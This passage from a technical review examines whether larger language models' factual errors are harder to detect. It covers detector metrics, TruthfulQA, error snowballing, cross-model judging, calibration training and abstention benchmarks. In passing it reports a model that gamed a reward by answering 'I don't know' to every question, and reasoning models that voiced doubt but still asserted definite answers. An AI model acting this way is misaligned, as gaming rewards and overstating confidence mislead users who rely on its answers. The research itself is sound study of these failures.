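A signal of error can also become less reliable in larger models because their correct answers vary more. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each question and calculated their entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many different answers. They expected high entropy to indicate guessing. On a set of programming problems, however, its AUROC fell as the models grew. Larger models solved more of the problems but often wrote a variety of correct programs, so variety was no longer a reliable sign of error. The falling AUROC therefore does not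 by itself show that the errors became harder to detect.

### Models trained on a known set of facts

*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (Hron, Culp and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct claim that detection gets harder with scale. Researchers seldom know whether an ordinary model's training text contained a given fact, so Hron and colleagues trained their own models, with about 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on facts from a database. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and the name of a song. To test a model, they gave it a subject and relation and had it fill in the object. They counted the answer as a hallucination if it matched no object listed for that pair in the training data.

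They then built separate detectors for each model from copies of that model. They sampled five answers for every subject and relation and trained the detectors on 90% of this data. Detectors trained by adjusting all the copied weights generally did better than those trained by adjusting only a final layer.

Hron and colleagues found that, for a fixed set of facts, larger models that trained for longer hallucinated less, with the rate falling to about 5% of answers about facts they had seen. The detectors' accuracy rose with model size, but the researchers recognised that this was weak evidence of better detection, because a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate when only 5% of answers are hallucinations.

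Hron and colleagues therefore used precision and recall. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations. Lowering the cut-off raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. They found that AUC-PR was lowest for the largest models and concluded that a more powerful model's hallucinations are harder to detect.

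The conclusion doesn't follow, because AUC-PR also depends on how common hallucinations are. One of their captions states that it doesn't, but a detector that guesses at random has an AUC-PR about equal to the share of hallucinations. Suppose a detector always flags 80% of hallucinations and 10% of correct answers. If half the answers are hallucinations, its precision is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 89%.

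If 5% are hallucinations, it is

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 30%.

The detector separates right from wrong equally well in both cases, and its AUROC would be the same.

Hron and colleagues acknowledge that the varying hallucination rates strongly affected their detectors. The rates probably affected training as well as scoring, since a detector for a model that rarely hallucinates has fewer hallucinations to learn from. Their experiment shows that a detector's alarms become less trustworthy when errors are rare, which matters in practice. They would have needed either AUROCs or detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate to show that the errors themselves are harder to recognise.

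The evidence that larger models' errors are not harder to detect has the same weakness. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) reports that a detector based on inconsistent answers had a similar AUC-PR on Phi-3 models with 3.8 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On one set of questions, the score for the smallest model was 0.69. But 65% of that model's answers were hallucinations, so random guessing would have scored about 0.65, and the detector had little room to do worse on the larger models.

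### Popular misconceptions

An older worry was that larger models would also repeat more misconceptions from their training text. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, called these errors "imitative falsehoods" and distinguished them from errors a model makes because it has learned too little. A larger model imitates its training text better, so it should repeat more misconceptions but make fewer errors from ignorance.

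TruthfulQA (2021) tested several model families from that period on 817 questions designed to elicit misconceptions. In general, the largest models were the least truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one about 60 times smaller. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered that a mirror is glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

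The small model's reply shows one reason for the trend. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, even if it did not address the question, and larger models gave more informative answers. The question selection also disadvantaged the largest GPT-3 model, because Lin and colleagues tested 437 of the questions on it and kept only those it did not consistently answer correctly. Neither point fully explains the trend, since larger models in other families also did worse when they only had to choose between supplied answers.

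The trend did not last. Lin and colleagues later added results showing that newer models, including some trained with human feedback or able to search the web, were more truthful. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that their own models did not do worse as they got larger when the prompt showed the answer options. The early result is therefore better understood as describing the models and prompts of 2021 than as a general law.

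Misconceptions can still escape detection when a model repeats them in every sample. Counting false answers doesn't show whether this problem grows with model size. Kapikiran and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with a much smaller model on these questions, and their P(True) results showed no sign that the problem was worse for the larger model.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In a long answer, one error can lead to others because the model continues from what it has already written. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) claims that errors snowball faster this way in larger models. The study used 11 models: six sizes of Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters), two of OLMo 3 and three of Llama 3. A Claude model divided each response into claims and checked them against web searches or, for one of the three sets of prompts, a fixed collection of web pages.

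Chakrabarti then estimated how the risk of an unsupported claim changes from the start of a response to its end:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × position + u.

Here p is the probability that a claim is unsupported, position runs from 0 at the start of a response to 1 at the end, and u allows the risk to be higher throughout some responses than others. The measure of degradation is (p₁ − p₀) / p₀, where p₀ is the estimated risk at the start and p₁ the estimated risk at the end. The table shows the results for Qwen3 on requests for long factual answers. The risk at the end can be calculated from the two columns before it.

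| Parameters | Risk at start | Relative rise | Risk at end | Slope b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63% | 14% | 72% | 0.40 |
| 1.7B | 38% | 49% | 57% | 0.75 |
| 4B | 27% | 87% | 49% | 1.00 |
| 8B | 21% | 97% | 42% | 0.98 |
| 14B | 19% | 82% | 34% | 0.81 |
| 32B | 11% | 153% | 28% | 1.14 |

The relative rise in risk was about eleven times as large for the biggest model as for the smallest. But the biggest model still had the lowest risk at the end, lower than the two smallest models had at the start. The abstract's opening claim that bigger models are less reliable does not match these results. Over whole responses, the share of supported claims rose from 37% to 75%.

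The relative rise is greater in larger models mostly because it is divided by a smaller starting risk. If the slope b were 1 for every model, the relative rise would be 31% for a model starting at 63% and 128% for one starting at 11%. Chakrabarti responds to this objection that the slope is statistically significant in 20 of 22 tests on two of the prompt sets. That supports the finding that responses get worse towards the end, but not the claim that they do so faster in larger models. The slopes themselves are more informative about that claim, and they rose up to 4 billion parameters and then showed no steady trend.

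The study also compared the risk of an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim with the risk after a supported one. It used only responses containing both kinds of claim, to limit the influence of topics a model knew nothing about. Between the 0.6B and 8B models, the risk fell from 80% to 50% after an unsupported claim and from 74% to 29% after a supported one. The ratio of the two risks rose from 1.08 to 1.71, but the difference between them was about 20 percentage points at every size from 1.7B to 8B.

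Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of sampled answers differ, was 28–34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first one in a response. Once a model has stated a false premise, its later statements can be consistent with it and with each other. If this makes follow-on errors harder to catch, larger models should benefit, because these errors made up 69% of the two kinds combined in the 8B model, compared with 86% in the 0.6B model.

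This comparison covers only unsupported claims. Semantic entropy may also be lower on correct claims late in a response, in which case it could distinguish correct claims from incorrect ones as well there as it does earlier. The labels are also uncertain because no person checked a sample of Claude's verdicts.

### Crossing judges and answerers

When models judge their own answers, a larger model may make errors that are harder to catch, but it may also be better at catching them. In the example at the start, the detection rate for the large model's errors would return to 77.5% if the detector caught 73% of hard errors instead of 40%.

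Researchers can separate the two effects by having models of each size judge answers from models of every size. The table gives invented AUROCs for two models.

| | Small judge | Large judge |
|---|---|---|
| Small model's answers | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Large model's answers | 0.65 | 0.80 |

A study of self-evaluation alone would find a modest improvement, from 0.75 for the small model to 0.80 for the large one. The full table shows that this is the net result of two larger effects that partly cancel. Using the large model as the judge raises the score by 0.13 or 0.15, depending on which model wrote the answers. The score falls by 0.10 or 0.08, depending on the judge, when the answers come from the large model instead of the small one.

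Kadavath and colleagues found this pattern in their base models, where the judge's improvement outweighed the added difficulty of judging the answers. That may not be true everywhere. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger judges were steadily better on questions of medium difficulty. On easy questions, the judge's strength made little difference, and on the hardest questions it helped only above a certain level. In some cases, including when the answers came from strong models, filtering with GPT-4o improved results little more than filtering with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

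Strong models can still catch some of their own errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models solve difficult mathematics problems and then judge each step of their own solutions, and compared these judgments with human labels. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. Approving every step would only have matched the share written correctly, so each model must have caught some of its own errors. Three models are too few to show whether this ability improves with capability.

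A study in which the same judges check answers from a small and a large model should report the share of wrong answers they reject separately from the share of right answers they accept. It should also compare errors on questions that both models got wrong. If the judges still miss more of the large model's errors, the difference must lie in the answers, since the questions are the same.

The judges should include models from other families. A model that learned a false fact may repeat it when answering and approve it when judging, and a larger model from the same family may have learned it from the same text. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a judge can therefore be excellent at detecting random errors and still miss many of the errors that the model it checks tends to make. Judges should be tested on errors that the answering model actually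 made, not on false statements written for the test. If a judge from another family and of similar ability catches many more of these errors, the model is missing errors that are not hard to detect in general.

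## How much depends on training rather than size?

Comparing models of the same size rules out size as the explanation for any difference between them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models reported which trivia questions they could answer. Of two Alibaba models with 14 billion parameters each, the older Qwen1.5 scored 0.21 and the newer Qwen2.5 scored 0.90. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 0.20, so the change of generation made about as much difference as a ninefold increase in size.

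To obtain the score, the researchers put each TriviaQA question to the model twice, in separate conversations. One prompt asked for the answer, and the other asked "Do you know the answer to the following question?" The hit rate H is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model replied yes, and the false-alarm rate F is the same share for wrongly answered questions. The score is

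d′type2 = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations, as in d′. A model that replies yes equally often whether its answers are right or wrong scores 0, and Park and colleagues call a score of about 1 moderate.

The published accuracies and rates of agreement are enough to calculate H and F. Qwen1.5 14B said it knew the answer to about 79% of the questions it got right and 72% of those it got wrong. For Qwen2.5 14B, the figures were about 44% and 15%. The newer model's claim to know an answer was a much better sign that the answer was right, although it denied knowing most of the answers it got right.

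The gap looks smaller by another measure. The AUROC that Park and colleagues calculated from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" was 0.65 for the older model and 0.71 for the newer one. If confidence in right and wrong answers followed two normal curves of equal width, those AUROCs would correspond to d′type2 scores of about 0.54 and 0.79. On that assumption, only about a third of the gap lies in the confidence itself, and the rest comes from how the models turned it into a yes or no. The newer model was also more accurate (69% compared with 47%), and d′type2, unlike the M-ratio, doesn't correct for skill.

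### Training a model to report what it knows

Park and colleagues then trained models on this task directly. Their method, ESMA (Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment), repeats four steps:

1. Make many copies of the model and add a little random noise to the weights of each.
2. Put the same pairs of questions to every copy.
3. Give each copy a reward of C + A per pair, where C is 1 if the answer is right and A is 1 if the yes or no matches whether it is right.
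4. Move the original weights towards the noise in the copies that earned more than average, and away from the noise in the others.

Both parts of the reward were necessary in this experiment. When the researchers rewarded only A, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to reply "I don't know" to every question, which made its claims of ignorance true. When they rewarded only C, the model became slightly more accurate but barely better at recognizing when it was right, with d′type2 rising from 0.20 to 0.24.

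The table shows the effect of the full method on Qwen2.5.

| Parameters | d′type2 before | d′type2 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 14B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Before training, d′type2 rose with each increase in model size, but afterwards it was nearly the same across sizes. After less than four hours of training on two graphics processors, the smallest model outperformed the 14B model without this training on both measures. Training raised Qwen1.5 14B's d′type2 from 0.21 to 0.88, which closed most of the gap with its successor, even though its accuracy was still 17 points lower.

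Training can raise a model's score without making it warn about more of its wrong answers. In the 1.5B model, training cut the share of wrong answers that the model claimed to know from 50% to 23%, while the share for right answers stayed at 58%. In Qwen2.5 14B, by the same calculation as before, the share rose from about 15% to 70% for wrong answers and from 44% to 93% for right ones. The trained 14B model therefore admits ignorance on far fewer of the questions it gets wrong. Its replies agree with the facts more often (78% of the time, up from 57%) largely because it now claims to know most of its right answers.

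Park and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the models had merely learned which kinds of question are easy. The gains carried over to three other sets of questions and, to a lesser extent, to Chinese, Korean and Spanish. The researchers also taught the 1.5B model facts about invented events, using half of a set of questions, and then applied ESMA to ordinary trivia. The model's d′type2 on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65. However, it could have achieved this without self-knowledge, simply by recognising the questions it had trained on, because it answered about half the questions correctly and those were probably mostly the half used in training.

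The gains were modest on school science questions that need some reasoning, with final scores between 0.22 and 0.53. The evolutionary procedure matters less than the reward. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It raised the 3B model's score from 0.29 to 0.87.

### Three families in three directions

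If training matters this much, the effect of size could differ from one developer to the next. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, reports exactly that. He gave 20 models 524 test items and, after each answer, asked whether they wanted to keep or withdraw it. His measure, the withdraw delta, is

P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right).

A model that withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones scores 30 points. One of the six tasks tests calibration, with 90 items. In a typical item, the model judges whether a claim about the speed of light is true or false and rates its confidence from 1 to 5. The table shows how many points the score on that task changes from the smallest model in each family to the largest.

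| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (80B, 235B, 480B) | 30.1 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (nano, mini, full) | 17.1 | 22.4 | 27.7 |
| Gemma (1B, 12B, 27B) | 18.3 | 18.3 | 16.7 |

Cacioli concludes that no universal law relates size to this kind of sensitivity. The data are compatible with that, but they are also compatible with no trend in any family. Each model saw each item once. Suppose a model gets 72 of the 90 items right and withdraws at the rates in the example above. With only 18 wrong answers, withdrawing one more of them would add 5.6 points to its delta. The standard error is

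√(0.4 × 0.6 / 18 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 72) = 0.12,

or 12 points, and the gap between two such models has a standard error of about 17. Qwen's fall of 19 points and GPT-5.4's rise of 11 are both within the range of chance. With only three models per family, the neat ordering adds little.

The largest Qwen model was also trained specifically for programming, so it differs from the other two in more than size. Averaged over five tasks, it had the highest delta of the three (31.2, compared with 29.5 and 23.1), so the apparent decline with size disappears. GPT-5.4's delta still rises with size when averaged, from 5.1 to 23.0 to 27.9. Across all the models, the correlation between accuracy and delta was only 0.16, so the two rankings look close to unrelated rather than largely inverted, as the paper states.

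Cacioli suggests that differences in training after the initial stage may explain the three directions. He can't test this with his data, but studies that train the same model in different ways can test it.

### What human feedback does to calibration

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developers train the assistant to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

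RLHF changes which token probabilities a model is trained to produce. In the initial training, a model does best when its probabilities match how often each token really comes next. If 70% of similar passages continue with "A" and 30% with "B", it should give them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Under RLHF, the model is rewarded for the response it gives, so if "A" is right 70% of the time, it gets the most reward by always answering "A". Its probability for "A" drifts towards 1, even though "A" is still right only 70% of the time. Developers normally penalise large departures from the original model, which limits the drift but doesn't remove it.

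Kadavath and colleagues looked at this briefly in 2022. Their RLHF models seemed poorly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but adjusting a single number, the temperature, made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. A model computes a score lᵢ for each option and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ / T) / Σ exp(lⱼ / T).

Raising the temperature T above 1 evens out the probabilities. At T = 2.5, for example, two options with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 change to 0.86 and 0.14, and two with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 change to 0.64 and 0.36.

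Adjusting the temperature works only because RLHF left the order of the probabilities largely intact. With two options, changing the temperature never alters which questions the model is more confident about, so AUROC stays the same. A temperature change therefore couldn't have restored the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones if RLHF had destroyed it.

More recent work also suggests that training improves calibration more easily than it improves AUROC. Park and colleagues applied an existing method of training models specifically for calibration to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Calibration error fell from 61–80% to 2–8%, but AUROC rose by only three or four points. Tao and colleagues compared base and chat versions of Qwen3 and found that later training does not always do harm. The claim that RLHF ruins calibration fairly describes some models from 2022,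 but it is a poor general rule for models whose developers now combine several kinds of training.

Adjusting the temperature does not improve the confidence a model states in words or as a percentage. According to *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025), studies consistently find that confidence read from token probabilities separates right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does. Stated confidence evidently omits some of the information in those probabilities.

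Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, tried to train that loss away. They wanted the confidence a model states for each sentence to match how consistently it makes the same claim when sampled repeatedly. During training, the model also had to predict how well it had achieved this for the whole response. If F is the share of sentences with matching confidence and P is the model's prediction of that share, its accuracy as a judge is

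Z = 1 − (P − F)².

The researchers trained the model with GRPO. When a response matched better than its group's average, they multiplied that part of its reward signal by 1 + Z, which gave more weight to responses the model had also judged accurately. The multiplier is 2 for a perfect prediction and 1.84 for a prediction of 0.9 when the true share was 0.5.

Training on 2,000 questions from a single set raised the average score over ten sets from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with a prompt designed to help. With training alone, two small open models scored higher than much larger commercial ones, though the exact difference in size is not public.

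However, a model that repeats the same wrong answer with 100% confidence also matches perfectly, so this kind of match isn't factuality detection. The two goals can conflict. For Llama, the new method raised the match from 0.77 under ordinary reinforcement learning to 0.84, but worsened the Brier score, which compares the model's consistency with its actual accuracy, from 0.20 to 0.26. For Qwen3, it improved both.

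### Long chains of reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train them to do this by rewarding correct final answers, which has greatly improved the models' mathematics and programming. *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models* tests whether self-assessment improves too, in five experiments on 17 models from five series. Reasoning ability rose reliably with model size, but the ability to tell correct inferences from incorrect ones did not, and in some series the smallest models were best at it.

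The study attributes this to the reasoning itself. Larger models produce long, nearly deterministic reasoning traces, writing much the same steps each time. This could make errors harder to detect using either token probabilities or agreement between sampled answers. The trace largely determines the final answer, so token probabilities are high even after a mistake. If the mistake recurs on every attempt, the sampled answers also agree.

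The best evidence for this cause comes from distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one's text. Small models became worse at self-assessment after training on large models' reasoning traces, and size can't explain the decline because it hadn't changed. But distillation also changes which questions a model gets wrong, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot. A cleaner test would shorten or replace the trace without changing the weights.

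The withdrawal test includes two comparisons between models of roughly the same size. The ordinary version of Qwen 80B had an average delta of 29.5 points, while the reasoning version had 1.5 and kept at least 95% of its answers on every task. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, including correct ones, while DeepSeek V3.2 without extended reasoning kept 97.8% on the calibration task. It seems that reasoning training can push a model towards keeping or withdrawing all its answers. Either extreme brings the delta close to zero, so a low delta doesn't show whether the model's underlying confidence got worse.

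There is also evidence that useful information builds up as a model reasons. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models mathematics problems, some of which were unanswerable, for example because a necessary condition was missing. They trained linear probes on activations from the reasoning traces to detect which problems were unanswerable. The probes' accuracy rose steadily through the trace and exceeded 0.8 by the end in most models. Recognising a defective problem is a different task from recognising one's own mistake, but the result is evidence against the idea that long reasoning simply erases signs that something is wrong.

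*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* makes the more general point that how well a model estimates when it will be wrong depends on where its competence comes from, as well as how much it has. Two models could be equally accurate, one by recalling facts and the other by working them out, but need different signals to catch their errors.

### Do models decline when they should?

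A signal helps a user only if something acts on it. The simplest action is for the model to decline to answer, which the Bielik models almost never did.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that nobody could properly answer as written. Some had false premises, some concerned events after the model's training, and others left out essential details. For example, one question was about a dog's dose of a medicine prescribed per kilogram, but it didn't give the dog's weight. The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which the model declined to answer or pointed out the problem.

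Average recall was almost the same in Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, but training affected it visibly. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, which had the same size and initial training. Recall was 24% lower on average in the reasoning versions, and it fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects their training had emphasised. Letting one of the reasoning models reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions but left recall unchanged or lower.

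The same study also tested Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Training the models to imitate good responses and learn from preferences generally raised recall, except on questions with missing context. The last stage, which rewards answers that software can verify as correct, lowered recall.

The automatic judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so its errors could hide small differences between model sizes. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Most of the questions have no right answer, whereas factuality detection concerns questions that have one, and a model that is good at spotting a missing weight could still be poor at spotting a wrong date.

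Size seemed to help in the mathematics experiment by Liu, Liu and colleagues, whose prompt invited the reply "I don't know". The Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek R1 declined 21% of the unanswerable problems at 7 billion parameters and 37% at 14 billion, and Qwen3 declined 47% at 8 billion and 54% at 14 billion. But a distilled Llama with 8 billion parameters declined only 17%, which is 30 percentage points below Qwen3 at the same size and a larger difference than either gain from increasing size.

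The report on ESMA provides some of the missing data for ordinary questions and more recent commercial models. The table, calculated from the published rates, shows how often three models from late 2025 replied no when asked whether they knew the answer to a trivia question.

| Model | Accuracy | "No" on questions it got wrong | "No" on questions it got right | d′type2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 47% | 16% | 0.95 |
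| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 23% | 5% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 12% | 3% | 0.68 |

None of the three models flagged half of its errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.2 were almost equally sensitive to the difference between their right and wrong answers, but Claude reported not knowing about twice as often as GPT on the questions each got wrong, and about three times as often on the questions each got right. The two seem to have similarly informative signals but different thresholds for reporting that they don't know.

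The yes-or-no question came in a separate conversation, so these figures measure what the models report, not what they would do. Cacioli tested behaviour on 72 further questions by letting models choose beforehand whether to answer, ask for a hint or decline. Two leading 2026 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each answered 71 of the 72 directly. Their scores imply that about six and eleven of those answers, respectively, were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average withdraw delta of all the models when asked afterwards, so a general inability to recognise errors can't explain why it answered the questions it got wrong instead of asking for a hint or declining.

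### A missing signal or an unrewarded one

The scoring rule in that last test partly explains the behaviour. A correct direct answer earned 1 point, a correct answer after a hint earned 0.5, and declining earned 0.25. So answering directly is the best choice whenever the chance of being right is above one half, even if a hint would guarantee a correct answer. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 had foreseen all six errors and asked for hints, it would have gained at most 3 points out of 72.

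The rewards in training are often less favourable to caution. Suppose a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. With probability p of being right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which beats declining when

p > c / (1 + c).

If the penalty for a wrong answer, c, is 0, as when a developer counts only correct answers, guessing is never worse than declining. Training on that score would teach a model to ignore even a perfect signal of whether its answer is right. With c = 1, the model should answer when its probability of being right, p, exceeds 50%, and with c = 3, when p exceeds 75%. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards with c = 0 explain the fall in recall. They found that models often expressed doubt in their reasoning traces but then gave a definite answer anyway.

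Several experiments indicate that models have a signal they don't use. On AbstentionBench, a system prompt describing when to decline raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without retraining. Liu, Liu and colleagues interrupted models that had got stuck on an unanswerable problem and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of these cases the model correctly declined at some point, though this figure is generous because it had several chances. Their more convincing result comes from a method that monitors the activations for signs that a problem is unanswerable and then steers the model towards declining. With this method, the distilled Llama declined 61% of the unanswerable problems, up from 17%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell by only about one point.

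*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tests whether models use their confidence to make better decisions, rather than asking them about themselves. It finds growing evidence that leading models released since early 2024 do. A follow-up, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, attributes part of the difference between models to their thresholds, which fits the comparison of Claude and GPT 5.2.

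Rewarding refusals does not by itself teach a model which questions to decline. Park and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, an earlier method that trains a model to decline questions beyond its knowledge. It did very well on its own measure, but accuracy fell from 43% to 21% and d′type2 fell from 0.44 to −0.24, meaning the model claimed knowledge slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

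Researchers can separate the two problems by measuring a continuous signal, such as token probabilities or a probe's output, alongside the model's decisions. If the signal's AUROC is high but the model still answers everything, a different threshold or reward should help. If the AUROC is near 0.5, a new threshold will only make the model withhold answers at random. The models may have had no useful signal on six trick questions in Cacioli's battery. Seventeen of the 20 models, large and small, got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet on it. But a model may keep an answer whether its confidence is 96% or 99%, so the signal may have been weak rather than absent.
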